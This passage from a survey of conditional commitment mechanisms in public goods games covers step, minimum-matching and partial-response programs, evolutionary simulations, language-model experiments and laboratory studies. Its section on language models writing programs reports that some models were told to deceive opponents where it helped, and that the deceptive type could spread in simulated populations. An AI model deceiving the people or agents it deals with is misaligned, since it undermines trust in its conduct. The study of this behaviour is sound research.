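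The choice of the largest profile matters. Heitzig also considers a version that picks the smallest profile in which everyone meets their commitment, and shows that for two players with step-shaped functions, contributions are then zero in every equilibrium. In an equilibrium with positive contributions, each player would have to give just enough to trigger the other's highest step, since otherwise they could give less and lose nothing. But if each player's highest step depends on the other's, the smallest profile that meets both commitments includes neither step.

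### Which profiles are equilibria

Heitzig's Theorem 1 shows that players can sustain in equilibrium any profile that leaves nobody worse off than without an agreement. No other profile is the outcome of a pure-strategy equilibrium. The others' contributions are never negative, so any player can do at least as well as without an agreement by submitting a function that is always zero.

To sustain a profile, players need only step commitments:

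```
STEP(targets)
  if every other player contributes at least their target:
      contribute own target
  else:
      contribute 0
```

Suppose everyone submits STEP with the same list of targets, and one player switches to another function. If that player still contributes at least their target, the others contribute no more than before, so the player gains nothing. If the player falls short, everyone else contributes nothing, and the player gets at most what they would get without an agreement.

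In the linear game, a player is at least as well off as without an agreement if

aᵢ ≤ m · (a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ)

In equilibrium, then, no player contributes more than a share m of the total, which is 40% in the running example. One player can contribute 1 while the other nine contribute 0.2 each, since 1 is about 36% of 2.8. That player gets 1.12 and the others get 1.92 each. If the nine contribute only 0.1 each, this is not an equilibrium, because the large contributor provides 53% of the total and gets 0.76, less than the endowment of 1. The same condition explains why all-or-nothing contributions required at least three contributors, since two would each provide half of the total and three each provide a third.

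The theorem therefore allows very unequal profiles as well as wasteful ones. If everyone's target is 0.05, each player gets 1.15, and no player can get more by acting alone.

The set of equilibrium outcomes would be even larger if functions were allowed to fall. In *Conditional strategy equilibrium*, Bastianello and Ismail (2021) let players submit any function of the others' actions and give everyone the worst payoff in the game if the functions do not determine an outcome. With four or more players, every profile can then be an equilibrium outcome, including one in which a single player contributes 1 and gets 0.4. Players can choose functions so that any deviation leaves no consistent outcome, which means no one gains by deviating. Gudmundsson and Hougaard prove a similar result and call their own construction highly artificial. When functions cannot fall, a consistent outcome always exists,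 and a player who withdraws is guaranteed at least 1.

Players who can plan together rule out more profiles. An equilibrium is strong if no group can deviate so that all its members gain. Heitzig proves in Theorem 2 that the strong equilibria produce exactly the profiles in the core, which are those where no group could make all its members better off by choosing its own contributions while everyone else contributed nothing. Step commitments again suffice. If a group deviates but still meets the outsiders' conditions, its members cannot all gain, because a core profile is already efficient. If it breaks those conditions, the outsiders stop contributing, and by the definition of the core the group's members cannot all do better alone. Among the all-or-nothing outcomes of the running example, the core contains the 56 with at least eight contributors, the same ones Reischmann found to be stable.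 The core is empty in some public goods problems, but Heitzig shows that it is never empty when benefits are linear.

### Finding an agreement by making counteroffers

Heitzig also describes how players might reach the core without negotiating. Everyone starts with a function that is always zero. One player at a time then looks at the profiles that the others' functions allow and picks a favourite. The player can replace their own function with a step commitment to that profile, or with an indifference-curve commitment, which offers as much as possible while still guaranteeing the same payoff. They can also choose any function between these two.

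The two-player game with m = 0.75 shows how this works with indifference-curve commitments. Player 1 moves first, when player 2 offers nothing, so player 1's favourite profile is zero contributions and a payoff of 1. Player 1 can contribute up to three times as much as player 2 without its payoff falling below 1, and it offers to contribute three times as much, up to a full unit. Player 2's favourite profile is now the one where player 2 contributes 1/3 and player 1 contributes a full unit. Player 2 gets 1.67 and player 1 still gets 1.

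According to Theorem 3, one such round always ends in the core. It does in the example, but player 2 takes the whole gain, and the two players together get 2.67 instead of the 3 they would get from full contribution. Heitzig concedes that a player who moves early will later see that a less generous offer would have earned more. If players instead commit once, in an order they all know, player 1 has the advantage. Player 1 offers 1/3 on condition that player 2 contributes 1, and gets the 1.67. Tremblay and Song study related games in which some players announce matching rates or fixed amounts before others contribute, and find that players can reach efficient levels under some circumstances.

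With less generous offers, the players need more rounds. Heitzig ran 100 simulations with three countries, in which one country revised its offer each year, and nearly all the simulations were close to the core after 30 years. His Theorem 4 states that if outcomes settle down under random offers of this kind, they almost surely settle in the core, but it is still a conjecture that they settle down.

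Learning by trial and error works less well. In the simplest test in *Improving International Climate Policy via Mutually Conditional Binding Commitments*, two countries earn a combined 1.442 without commitments and could earn 1.496. Agents trained by reinforcement learning, which adjusts behaviour according to past rewards, earned about 1.47, roughly halfway between the two. The paper attributes this mostly to the learning algorithm, but also to a difficulty in the mechanism. A player who has promised too much must add a lower offer before removing the higher one. The lower offer has no effect until the higher one is removed, so adding it gives the agent no reward to learn from.

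### Matching the lowest contribution

With a minimum-matching program, a player only has to pick a cap. When all players use these programs, the lowest cap sets everyone's contribution. Suppose ten players submit MINIMUM-MATCHING and the lowest cap is 0.6. The player with that cap contributes at most 0.6, and nobody contributes more than the lowest contribution among the others, so 0.6 is an upper limit for everyone. If all ten contribute 0.6, they satisfy every program's rule.

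Any common cap c from 0 to 1 is an equilibrium, even one as low as 0.05. If all ten players set their caps at c, each gets 1 + 3c. A player who contributes less than c lowers the other nine contributions to the same amount and loses 3 for each unit of the cut. A player who contributes more than c loses 0.6 for each extra unit, because the others stay at their caps.

The players still have a good reason to choose the highest cap. If M is the lowest cap among the others, a player with cap c gets

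1 + 3 · (the smaller of c and M)

Raising c never reduces this payoff and increases it whenever c is below M. A cap of 1 is therefore weakly dominant, meaning it is never worse than another cap and sometimes better. Ten players can each work this out without ever having spoken to one another. Players using quorum programs have no comparable guide, because each would like to be left outside the group while the others contribute, which minimum matching makes impossible.

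The advice holds only if the others also match the minimum. Against nine unconditional contributors, or nine copies of QUORUM(8), a player does better by contributing nothing. One player who contributes nothing reduces everyone's contribution to zero, as under unanimity.

Gudmundsson and Hougaard study the same rule in weakest-link games, where the benefit depends only on the lowest contribution and anything a player gives beyond it is wasted. In experiments, people usually fail to coordinate on high contributions in these games because each fears that someone else will give little. A player who commits to matching the minimum never wastes anything. In the linear public goods game, by contrast, contributions above the minimum have value, and the programs create the dependence on the lowest contributor.

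### Players with different costs and benefits

Players who differ in their costs and benefits will not all want the highest level. Heitzig's example has three countries that reduce their emissions by amounts q₁, q₂ and q₃, with a total of Q. Country i's payoff is

bᵢ · Q − qᵢ² / (2gᵢ)

The three countries have benefits b of 1, 1.5 and 2, and cost coefficients g of 2, 1 and 1.5. A higher g means cheaper reductions, so country 1 can reduce emissions most cheaply, but it also benefits least. Each reduction costs more than the one before it. Without an agreement, each country stops when a further unit would cost more than its own benefit, so the countries reduce emissions by b·g, or 2, 1.5 and 3 units.

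If all three reduce by the same amount q, each country's payoff becomes 3b·q − q²/(2g), which is highest at q = 3b·g. The preferred common levels are therefore 6, 4.5 and 9. Each country does best to set its cap at its preferred level. If the other caps are higher, its own cap sets the common level. If another cap is lower, raising its own cap changes nothing, and lowering it below that other cap moves the outcome further from its preferred level. Country 2's cap is the lowest, so all three reduce by 4.5.

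Serizawa (1996), in *Strategy-Proof and Individually Rational Social Choice Functions for Public Good Economies*, derives a related principle by looking for procedures that players cannot manipulate by misstating their preferences and that leave nobody worse off for taking part. With two further conditions, every such procedure shares the costs and sets the level by a "minimum demand principle", which gives the least willing player control over the level.

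The joint optimum maximizes the three countries' total payoff. At that point, a further unit of reduction costs each country 4.5, the sum of the three countries' benefits from that unit.

| Arrangement | Reductions by countries 1, 2 and 3 | Country 1 gets | Country 2 gets | Country 3 gets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 2, 1.5, 3 | 5.5 | 8.6 | 10.0 | 24.1 |
| Minimum matching | 4.5, 4.5, 4.5 | 8.4 | 10.1 | 20.3 | 38.8 |
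| Highest total that leaves no country worse off | 7.5, 4.8, 7.2 | 5.5 | 17.7 | 21.7 | 44.9 |
| Joint optimum | 9, 4.5, 6.75 | 0 | 20.3 | 25.3 | 45.6 |

Minimum matching achieves about two-thirds of the possible improvement, and all three countries gain. At the joint optimum, country 1 contributes so much that it gets nothing. Heitzig describes this profile as an ordinary equilibrium outcome of his mechanism, though not a strong equilibrium. But his Theorem 1 excludes it, since country 1 would get 5.5 by withdrawing. Step commitments can reach the outcome in the third row, with a total of 44.9, if the countries agree on those targets.

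Minimum matching also leaves some mutually beneficial agreements unmade. If country 1 raised its reductions from 4.5 to 5 in return for country 3 raising its own from 4.5 to 5.25, each would gain about 0.06, so the common level of 4.5 is not in the core. Country 2 would gain 1.9 without changing its reductions.

Schmidt and Ockenfels (2021), in *Focusing climate negotiations on a uniform common commitment can promote cooperation*, argue from a laboratory experiment and a theoretical analysis that the kind of commitment under negotiation strongly affects whether countries cooperate. They suggest a minimum carbon price as the common commitment. A common price p would lead the three countries to reduce by 2p, p and 1.5p, with larger reductions where reducing costs less. But country 1 would then get 4.5p − p², which is never more than 5.06. It would be better off with no agreement, so it would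 need side payments from the other two to accept any common price. Requiring equal quantities is a cruder rule, but all three countries would accept it in this example.

### Responding to a cut with a smaller cut

Minimum matching answers a cut with equal cuts by everybody, which is far more than deterrence requires. Suppose all n players contribute 1, and one player cuts their contribution by d. If each of the others responds with a cut of r·d, the first player saves d and loses m·d·(1 + (n − 1)·r) from the fund. The cut does not pay if

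r ≥ (1/m − 1) / (n − 1)

In the running example, the right-hand side is 1.5/9, or one sixth. The nine others together withdraw 1.5 units in response to a full defection, whereas players limited to all-or-nothing contributions had to round this up to two.

At a response rate of exactly one sixth, a lone defector gets 4, the same as it would get by contributing. The other nine still contribute 5/6 each and get 3.17. Their combined loss is 7.5, compared with 8.8 when two of them stop contributing completely and 27 under unanimity.

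A program that achieves this has to allow for echoes. When one player defects and the other nine cut back, each of the nine also sees the cuts of the other eight. The following program responds to the total amount missing:

```
PARTIAL-RESPONSE(s)
  missing = sum of (1 - contribution) over the other players
  contribute 1 - s * missing, or 0 if that is negative
```

If one player contributes nothing, each of the others cuts their contribution by x, where x = s·(1 + 8x). For x to be one sixth, s must be 1/14. More than half of each cut is then a response to the other players' responses.

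The borderline rate deters only the first defector. Once one player contributes nothing regardless of what the others do, only eight players can respond to a second defection, and the knock-on cuts among them are smaller because the first defector does not react. Each of the eight cuts its contribution by a seventh of the second player's cut. Their combined response is 8/7, below the required 1.5, so the second defector's payoff rises from 3.17 to 3.29. A third player and every player after that then also gain by defecting.

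A slightly stronger response fixes the second case. With s = 3/37, or about 0.08, a second defector gets exactly 3 either way.

| Players who contribute nothing | s = 1/14: others contribute | Contributor gets | Defector gets | s = 3/37: others contribute | Contributor gets | Defector gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4.00 | – | 1 | 4.00 | – |
| 1 | 0.83 | 3.17 | 4.00 | 0.77 | 3.00 | 3.77 |
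| 2 | 0.71 | 2.57 | 3.29 | 0.63 | 2.38 | 3.00 |
| 3 | 0.63 | 2.13 | 2.75 | 0.53 | 1.95 | 2.47 |

The stronger program also performs well when programs sometimes fail. If each program fails 5% of the time, ten copies of PARTIAL-RESPONSE(3/37) give an average payoff of 3.58. Of the three designs compared earlier, only a shared threshold of 9 does better, at 3.65. A player who could see every failure before acting would gain less than 0.01 on average by departing from the program, compared with 0.38 under that threshold. Players who can contribute fractions of a unit can therefore get most of the benefit of slack while having very little incentive to deviate.

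The program's weakness is that it can contribute at a loss. Against nine defectors, PARTIAL-RESPONSE(3/37) contributes 0.27, which leaves its owner with 0.84 instead of 1. The owner can prevent this by capping the program's contribution at two-thirds of the others' combined contributions, the break-even point when m = 0.4. The cap has no effect when at least three players contribute.

The limit that provides this protection also makes zero contributions by everyone a consistent outcome when ten copies of the program play together, so the players again depend on a procedure that selects the largest outcome. Without the limit, full contribution is the only consistent outcome, because if everyone cut their contributions by the same amount, each program would respond with a cut only 27/37 as large.

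### How matching rules react to a shortfall

A step commitment is the harshest of these rules when the shortfall is small. Suppose nine players follow the same rule and the tenth contributes either 0.9 or nothing.

| Rule of the other nine | They contribute if one player gives 0.9 | They contribute if one player gives 0 | Payoff for giving 0.9 | Payoff for giving 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step commitment to full contribution | 0 | 0 | 0.46 | 1.00 |
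| Match the lowest | 0.9 | 0 | 3.70 | 1.00 |
| Match the average | 0.9 | 0 | 3.70 | 1.00 |
| Match the 8th highest | 1 | 1 | 4.06 | 4.60 |
| PARTIAL-RESPONSE(3/37) | 0.98 | 0.77 | 3.98 | 3.77 |

Under a step commitment, a player who misses the target by a tenth does worse than one who gives nothing, because the player still contributes 0.9 while the others all stop contributing. Smooth functions avoid this sudden drop in contributions. *Improving International Climate Policy via Mutually Conditional Binding Commitments* notes that if a recession forces one country to promise less, smooth functions adjust every other country's obligation without new legislation.

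Matching the average is as harsh as matching the lowest contribution. If one player contributes nothing and the other nine contribute 1, each of the nine sees an average of 8/9 and cuts back slightly to match it. These cuts lower the average, so the nine cut back again, and the process ends only when everyone is at zero. Average matching is PARTIAL-RESPONSE with s = 1/9, the smallest s at which these repeated cuts eventually add up to the whole of the lone player's cut for each of the others.

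The two rules differ when several players ignore the others. Suppose one player always contributes 1, another always contributes nothing, and the other eight match. Minimum-matchers contribute nothing, while average-matchers settle at 0.5, halfway between the two fixed contributions, and get 2.5 each.

Gudmundsson and Hougaard argue for matching the average contribution in public goods games. They want a rule that does at least as well against any shared convention as following that convention would, and that responds identically whenever the others' contributions are worth the same to the player. In the linear game, only the others' total matters to a player, so a rule based on the lowest contribution fails the second requirement. That requirement is a reasonable way to simplify a rule, but it ignores how the rule affects the others' incentives. Matching the lowest contribution deters a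 lone defector just as well as matching the average.

When contributions come in fixed steps, players also have to round the average, and the result depends on whether they round up or down. Suppose they can contribute only in tenths. If they round down, a player who gives 0.9 lowers everyone to 0.9, and a player who gives nothing lowers everyone to zero. If they round up, one player can cut their contribution from 1 to 0.2 and the others still see an average above 0.9, which they round to 1. That player gets 4.48, so rounding up is not an equilibrium. If players can contribute only whole units, rounding down gives the unanimity program, while rounding up gives QUORUM(2), which contributes as soon as one other player does.

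Matching the k-th highest of the others' contributions brings back the problem of slack. With whole units, this rule is the same as QUORUM(k + 1), so matching the 8th highest corresponds to a threshold of 9. Both tolerate one accident, but also one free-rider.

Matching the lowest or the average contribution has another weakness that appears only with continuous contributions. Suppose nine players match the lowest contribution, and the tenth submits a program that gives 99% of the lowest. The nine follow the tenth down, the tenth goes 1% lower again, and the only consistent outcome is that everyone contributes zero. The same happens if the nine match the average. The tenth player gains nothing and may have intended only a small discount or a margin for error. Nine copies of PARTIAL-RESPONSE(3/37) would instead contribute 0.997 each, because each response is smaller than the shortfall that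 caused it.

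## Computer experiments with evolving populations and language models

Equilibrium analysis does not show whether a conditional rule can spread when few players use it, or whether players would write such programs at all. Researchers have studied how rules spread using populations in which successful rules multiply, and have begun to use language models to study whether players would write them. In the population models, players inherit their rules or copy them from others, rather than reading code or choosing a threshold because it forms an equilibrium.

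### Contributing if enough others did so last time

*The Evolution of Reciprocity in Sizable Groups* (Boyd and Richerson, 1988) sets out the basic problem in a mathematical model that later simulations built on. Players interact in groups for several rounds. A reciprocator contributes in the first round, and afterwards only if enough of the others contributed in the previous round. Strategies that earn more become more common.

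The running example shows how this works. Suppose groups of ten play eleven rounds on average, with a marginal return of 0.4. A share p of the population are reciprocators who need all nine others to contribute, and the rest always defect. In the first round, a reciprocator earns 0.6 less than a defector would in the same group. If all nine of the others are reciprocators, which has probability p⁹, the reciprocator then earns 3 more in each of the ten remaining rounds. In any other group, contributions stop after the first round. Reciprocators therefore earn more than defectors when

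10 · p⁹ · 3 > 0.6

This requires p to be at least 65%. Reciprocators die out below that share and take over above it. With the same marginal return, the required share is 49% in groups of five, 78% in groups of twenty and 94% in groups of a hundred. Boyd and Richerson conclude that the conditions for reciprocity to evolve become extremely restrictive as groups grow.

A more tolerant rule spreads more easily but never takes over completely. If reciprocators contribute when at least eight of the nine others do, they gain ground once they make up 52% of the population. Their share then settles at about 97%, because a rare defector can free-ride on nine reciprocators who tolerate one non-contributor. Like the accidental failures discussed earlier, the remaining 3% of defectors make each contributor pivotal often enough for contributing to be worthwhile.

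A rare strategy can also spread if players who use it tend to be grouped together. Suppose a strategy is very rare overall, but when one player in a group uses it, each of the others does too with probability q. In pairs with a marginal return of 0.75, unconditional contributors need q to be above 33% to spread, whereas reciprocators need only about 4%. In the groups of ten, both need about 17%. Reciprocity hardly helps there because all nine other members are very unlikely to be reciprocators.

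Part of the difficulty is that reciprocators have to contribute once before they learn anything about their group. Players who know one another's rules in advance avoid this uninformed contribution.

### The most cautious players on a grid

In Szolnoki and Perc's simulations, players know in advance who is willing to contribute. The players occupy a square grid, and each belongs to five groups of five, one centred on the player and one on each of the four neighbours. The game multiplies each group's fund by a factor r and divides it equally, so the marginal return is r/5. At each step, a random player may pass its strategy to a random neighbour. This is more likely the more the player earns relative to the neighbour, but players sometimes copy a neighbour who earns less.

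With only unconditional contributors and defectors, contributors die out when the multiplication factor r is 3.748 or lower, a marginal return of about 0.75. Szolnoki and Perc then added one conditional type at a time and gave each of the three strategies a third of the grid. The conditional type contributed only if enough others in its group were willing to, and the more it required, the lower the r at which contributions survived. When it required all four others, defectors disappeared even as r approached 1, where contributing barely benefits the group.

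Szolnoki and Perc roughly estimate the critical factor at 5 − i for players who need i others before they contribute. This gives 5 for unconditional contributors, well above the simulated value, but the formula correctly predicts that the critical factor falls as players become more cautious.

The most cautious type succeeds because it earns more than defectors where the two meet. On a straight border between them, a cautious player belongs to four groups that contain a defector and contributes to none of them. Its fifth group, centred one step back from the border, contains only cautious players, so the player contributes there and earns a net r − 1. A defector across the border earns nothing, because nobody contributes to any group it belongs to.

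At r = 1.05, the cautious player's advantage is only 0.05. Under the copying rule, the defector copies the cautious player with a probability of 52.5%, compared with 47.5% for the reverse. In a simulation on a 200 by 200 grid of players, this small bias was enough for cautious players to enclose the defectors in isolated patches within 100 steps, and the patches later vanished. The players along the edges of these patches mostly withheld their contributions, which shielded the contributors behind them.

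When all six types start together at a low r, defectors first drive out the four less cautious types. The most cautious type can spread freely only after that, because the others had been taking territory from it. At r = 4.5, all the contributing types outlast the defectors. Everyone then contributes and earns the same, so one type eventually fills the grid by chance. Szolnoki and Perc found that the most cautious type was almost certain to win near r = 1, while all five contributing types were about equally likely to win at high r.

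They argue that none of this can happen in a well-mixed population, where players meet at random, because cautious players would almost always meet a defector. That seems too strong if the population contains only these two types. When half of the players are cautious, one in sixteen of them is in a group of five without a defector. It gains there and loses nothing elsewhere, so cautious players do slightly better than defectors on average. But the advantage nearly disappears when cautious players are rare. At a share of 10%, only one in 10,000 of them is in such a group, and chance could easily eliminate the strategy. The grid solves this problem by keeping similar players together.

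The simulations also favour cautious types because they leave out accidents. Players sometimes copy a worse strategy, but those willing to contribute never fail to do so by accident. If each player failed to contribute 5% of the time, 23% of groups made up entirely of the most cautious type would collapse in any given round. The simulations also leave out pivotal-only players, who would threaten the more tolerant types.

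### Commitments that take effect at a threshold

A threshold has much less effect when players can break their promises. Flores and Han (2024), in *Evolution of commitment in the spatial Public Goods Game through institutional incentives*, also placed players in groups of five, on a 100 by 100 grid. Each player first decides whether to commit to contributing. The commitment takes effect if enough group members join, and Flores and Han set this threshold for the whole population. A player's strategy specifies whether to commit, whether to contribute if the commitment takes effect and whether to contribute if it doesn't. This gives eight strategies, including some in which players commit and then defect.

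Without rewards or punishments, only a threshold of 3 raised contributions noticeably above those in the ordinary game. At lower thresholds, only players who did not commit survived. Some of them contributed in groups without a commitment and free-rode in groups with one. At higher thresholds, only players who committed survived, but many of them broke their promises. In both cases, the commitment no longer distinguished contributors from defectors.

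At a threshold of 3, committed and uncommitted players coexisted. Some groups formed a commitment and others did not, so players who contributed in only one of these situations sometimes withheld when they met defectors. This gave them an advantage over players who always defected.

Punishment changed which thresholds worked best. Flores and Han gave each group a fixed punishment budget and spent it equally on punishing each player who committed and then defected. Strong punishment combined with a threshold of 4 or 5 produced the most contributions. At high thresholds most surviving players had committed, so those who defected could be fined. Weak punishment worked best at intermediate thresholds, where contributions survived at lower values of r than at other thresholds.

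Splitting the budget makes the fine depend on how many players break their promise. With r = 3.6, a committed player gains 0.28 by defecting. If the budget is 0.19 per group member, a lone offender in a group of five pays 0.95, which is enough to deter defection. If all five defect, each pays only 0.19, which is less than the gain.

With a threshold of 5 and weak punishment, some contributions survived even at r = 1.1 because three strategies kept replacing one another. Players who committed but defected displaced those who committed and contributed. Uncommitted defectors paid no fines, so they then displaced the committed defectors. Players who contributed only under a commitment displaced the uncommitted defectors by forming clusters, and the cycle began again.

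When players who kept their commitments shared a bonus, the threshold mattered much less, and contributions were common at every level. A large enough bonus supports committed contributors directly, whereas defectors can avoid punishment by never committing.

These results are consistent with the finding that unanimity programs form an equilibrium, because those programs count contributions instead of promises. In Flores and Han's simulations, four players could contribute because a fifth had committed, and the fifth could still keep its money. Players also had no influence over the threshold, and Flores and Han suggest studying individual thresholds in later work.

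### Programs that partly see each other

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* combines evolving populations with programs that respond to one another's code. Its experiments use a library of eight programs for the two-player prisoner's dilemma, including unconditional cooperators and defectors and a version of FairBot with a limited proof search. Each program receives probabilities for which of the eight it faces, rather than its opponent's full code.

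The experiments vary two quantities, transparency and caution. Transparency is the share of a program's uncertainty about the other program that is removed by the information it receives, from 0 to 100%. Caution is the minimum probability a program must assign to its opponent being one it would cooperate with before it cooperates. For each combination of the two, the researchers looked for equilibria and simulated populations in which programs with above-average payoffs became more common.

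Full cooperation appeared abruptly as transparency rose. When programs required a probability of 80%, every equilibrium was mutual defection at 47% transparency. At 48%, a fully cooperative equilibrium existed and every simulated population reached it. When programs required 50%, the transition came at 14% transparency if the information was about their behaviour, and at 7% if it was about the structure of their code. Programs that required certainty needed full transparency to cooperate.

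The single sharp transition depends on an assumption about how long a proof must be to show that another proof search fails, which is an unsolved problem in logic. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still led to full cooperation, but there was no single transition point.

Larger groups would probably need more transparency. A unanimity program that required 80% confidence in all nine other players together would need about 97.5% confidence in each, if its estimates for them were independent. A quorum program that didn't need every player would require less confidence in each.

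### Language models that write programs

The programs in that library were fixed in advance, but in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, language models wrote their own. The paper first tested whether models could understand such programs, using 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each model had to predict from the code alone whether a strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against a player that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time with the strategies' names hidden, and 84% with every name in the code replaced by a meaningless string.

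A quorum program has to make several such judgments at once. If its errors were independent and it judged each program correctly 88% of the time, it would judge all nine others correctly only 32% of the time and make at most one mistake 70% of the time. These figures are based on models released in 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. But the test was easier than a quorum program's task in one respect, because an unconditional cooperator does not react to the program under study.

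In the main experiment, two copies of the model Kimi K2 wrote Python programs to play against each other. Each program could read the other's code while running. After ten rounds of play, both models saw the opposing program and the results, then wrote new programs. They did this ten times in each of ten runs. The researchers told some models simply to maximise their payoff, others to do so without deception, and a third group to deceive where it helped.

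The programs used their opponent's code most at the start. In later attempts they relied more on the history of play, though the models kept adapting to the programs they had seen. A second language model classified only 9.9% of the later strategies as unrelated to the opponent's previous program. In the prisoner's dilemma, the programs became simpler over time and often resembled tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last action.

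Models with cooperative instructions lost only a moderate amount of payoff to the other two types. The researchers then used the average payoffs to simulate how the three types would spread. In the prisoner's dilemma, either the cooperative or the deceptive type could take over, depending on the starting population. In a second game, where two players collect coins on a grid, the type that simply maximised its payoff always won.

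The experiment shows that language models can write programs that respond to another program's code. It gives weaker evidence about whether reading code produces cooperation, because tit-for-tat can sustain cooperation in a repeated game even if the programs can't read each other's code. The simulated populations also compared only three types of instruction, so a stable mixture of them need not be a program equilibrium, since a program that none of the models wrote might still do better.

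### Language models that know how similar they are

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told language models how similar their decision-making was to that of the other players, on a scale from 0 to 100%. The models were instructed to maximise their own points, and they chose how to play a single game without writing programs. A similarity score gives players much less information than code, but it resembles a looser form of copy-checking.

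In the two-player prisoner's dilemma, six of the nine models moved from defection at 0% similarity to full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini always defected. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity, but never at 100%.

Kundu and colleagues also tested five of the models in a public goods game with three players and a marginal return of 0.5. Only Gemini 3 Flash contributed at high rates, starting at a similarity of 60%. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B never contributed more than 42% of the time, and Gemma contributed only at 100% similarity. Claude Haiku 4.5 never contributed. Each result is based on ten samples, so small differences mean little, but the drop from the two-player game is large.

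The incentives do not explain this drop. Suppose each of the other two players contributes with probability b if you do, and otherwise withholds. Contributing then gives you an average of

0.5 · (1 + 2b)

When b is above 50%, this is more than the 1 you would get if everyone withheld. The same calculation for the study's prisoner's dilemma also gives a cutoff of 50%. Kundu and colleagues derive this common cutoff, but suggest that three players find cooperation harder because two others who are each 50% similar would both join only 25% of the time. In a linear public goods game, another player's contribution is worth 0.5 whether or not the third player also contributes, so the chance that both join doesn't matter as it would if the good required everyone to contribute.

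The models also responded to scores that carried no information. In the two-player game, Gemini and Claude cooperated at high scores even when the prompt based the score on random coin tosses or die rolls. DeepSeek and Gemma mostly ignored such scores, but still cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when the score was 100%. Wording also affected Gemma, which cooperated only at a difference of 0% when the prompt described how different the players were instead of how similar.

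A similarity score is a weak substitute for a quorum program. It may predict what another player will do, but it does not make that player's contribution depend on anyone else's. A player with a high score can still defect without triggering a response.

### Language models that see past contributions

In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, Ilami and Heydari (2026) studied larger groups, each with ten copies of a small model, Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters. The players could not send messages, but they learned the group's overall result after each of the 20 rounds. The researchers also let some players see certain others' past contributions, using between 0 and 90 one-way links. With 90 links, every player could see all nine others. Each setting had 12 runs.

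In the ordinary public goods game, each player could contribute up to 20 tokens per round, with a marginal return of 0.5. The group's total payoff, with later rounds counting slightly less, was 9,299 without links and 5,514 with all 90 links. These totals correspond to average contributions of about 13 and 6 tokens per player, respectively. Seeing one another's contributions led the players to imitate low contributions more than high ones.

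In a second game, the good had its own threshold. The group received nothing until its contributions over all rounds totaled 800 tokens, and then shared 400 tokens in every remaining round. Players did not know the required total at the start, but after each round they learned how many tokens were still missing. If everyone contributed the maximum, the group would reach the threshold in four rounds.

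More information had an uneven effect. The group's payoff fell from 3,628 without links to 3,057 with 40, recovered to 3,572 with more links, and fell to 2,793 with all 90. Ilami and Heydari suggest that seeing others' contributions can spread free-riding but can also help a group coordinate to reach the threshold. Results varied widely between runs at the intermediate settings, so the evidence for the recovery is weaker than for the overall decline.

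With 40 links, their arrangement also mattered. In both public goods games, the worst arrangement split the players into two tightly connected communities with a single bridge between them. Clustering had the opposite effect in the grid simulations of Szolnoki and Perc. Ilami and Heydari attribute the difference to how their players learn, since they do not copy whoever earns the most and never see one another's payoffs. Another likely reason is that all ten players share one fund. On the grid, contributors in a cluster keep most of the benefit, but when two communities share a fund, defectors in one benefit from contributors in the other.

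The decline in contributions need not conflict with the finding that transparency helps two programs cooperate, because players in the two experiments learn different things. A program that knows another program's rule can make its own cooperation depend on that rule. A language model that sees last round's contributions learns only what others have already done, and nothing commits it to respond in a particular way. The language-model results come from one small model, and Ilami and Heydari do not claim that they hold for others.

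### An experiment that nobody has yet run

None of these experiments lets three or more programs read one another and set their own quorums. Only two involve programs reading or recognising other programs, and both have just two players. The experiments with larger groups give players other information instead.

| Study | Players in a game | What players respond to | Who sets the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
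| Boyd and Richerson | Any number | Contributions in the last round | Each player's inherited rule |
| Szolnoki and Perc | 5 | Others' willingness to contribute | Each player's copied rule |
| Flores and Han | 5 | Whether enough players committed | The researchers |
| *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* | 2 | Partial information about the other program | No contribution threshold |
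| *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* | 2 | The other program's code and past play | No contribution threshold |
| Kundu and colleagues | 2 or 3 | A similarity score | No contribution threshold |
| Ilami and Heydari | 10 | The group's results and some past contributions | The researchers, in one game |

*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* proposes larger groups as a next step, mainly to study coalitions. To test quorum programs directly, researchers could have ten language models each write a program for the running example, without a common template. They could then compare a single attempt with repeated attempts in which the models see one another's code and revise their thresholds. They could also make some programs fail at random, to see whether the models set thresholds that tolerate some failures and whether other models exploit that tolerance.

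Such a test would have to separate programming errors from disagreements over who contributes. Ten models might all write programs that correctly predict one another's actions and still end up with 1 each, as can happen in the game of chicken described earlier between the last two players to choose.

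## Laboratory experiments with human players

Economists have tested rules much like quorum programs in experiments with people. Each subject submits an offer such as "I contribute if at least k players contribute in total", and a computer carries out the offers. Such an offer is a quorum program in which the subject chooses only the threshold.

### A game with 27 equilibria

In *Conditional vs. Voluntary Contribution Mechanism*, Reischmann (2015) recruited 195 people, mostly students, and put them in groups of five that stayed together for 20 periods. In each period, every player received 10 points and either kept or invested all of them in a group project. Each investment paid 6 points to every member of the group, so the marginal return was 0.6.

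Some groups played the ordinary game, in which players choose whether to invest. In the other groups, each player picked one of six offers, ranging from "contribute in any case" to "contribute in no case". The thresholds in the instructions excluded the player making the offer, so "at least three others" is a threshold of 4 in this report. The computer then found the largest number of players who could contribute without violating anyone's condition, the same outcome that elimination finds for quorum programs.

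| Number of contributors | Each contributor gets | Each non-contributor gets |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 30 | – |
| 4 | 24 | 34 |
| 3 | 18 | 28 |
| 2 | 12 | 22 |
| 1 | 6 | 16 |
| 0 | – | 10 |

With quorum offers, 27 of the 32 possible outcomes are equilibria, all except the five in which one player contributes alone. Six of the 27, those with four or five contributors, are Pareto efficient. Outcomes with three contributors are not, because the two outsiders could both join and get 30 instead of 28, and the original three would gain even more.

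### Offers that others cannot exploit

Reischmann uses the adjustment process described earlier to predict which equilibrium a group will reach. Players switch only to better responses, meaning offers that would leave them at least as well off as before if everyone else repeated their last offer. He cites experiments by Healy in which this assumption described behaviour in repeated public goods games well.

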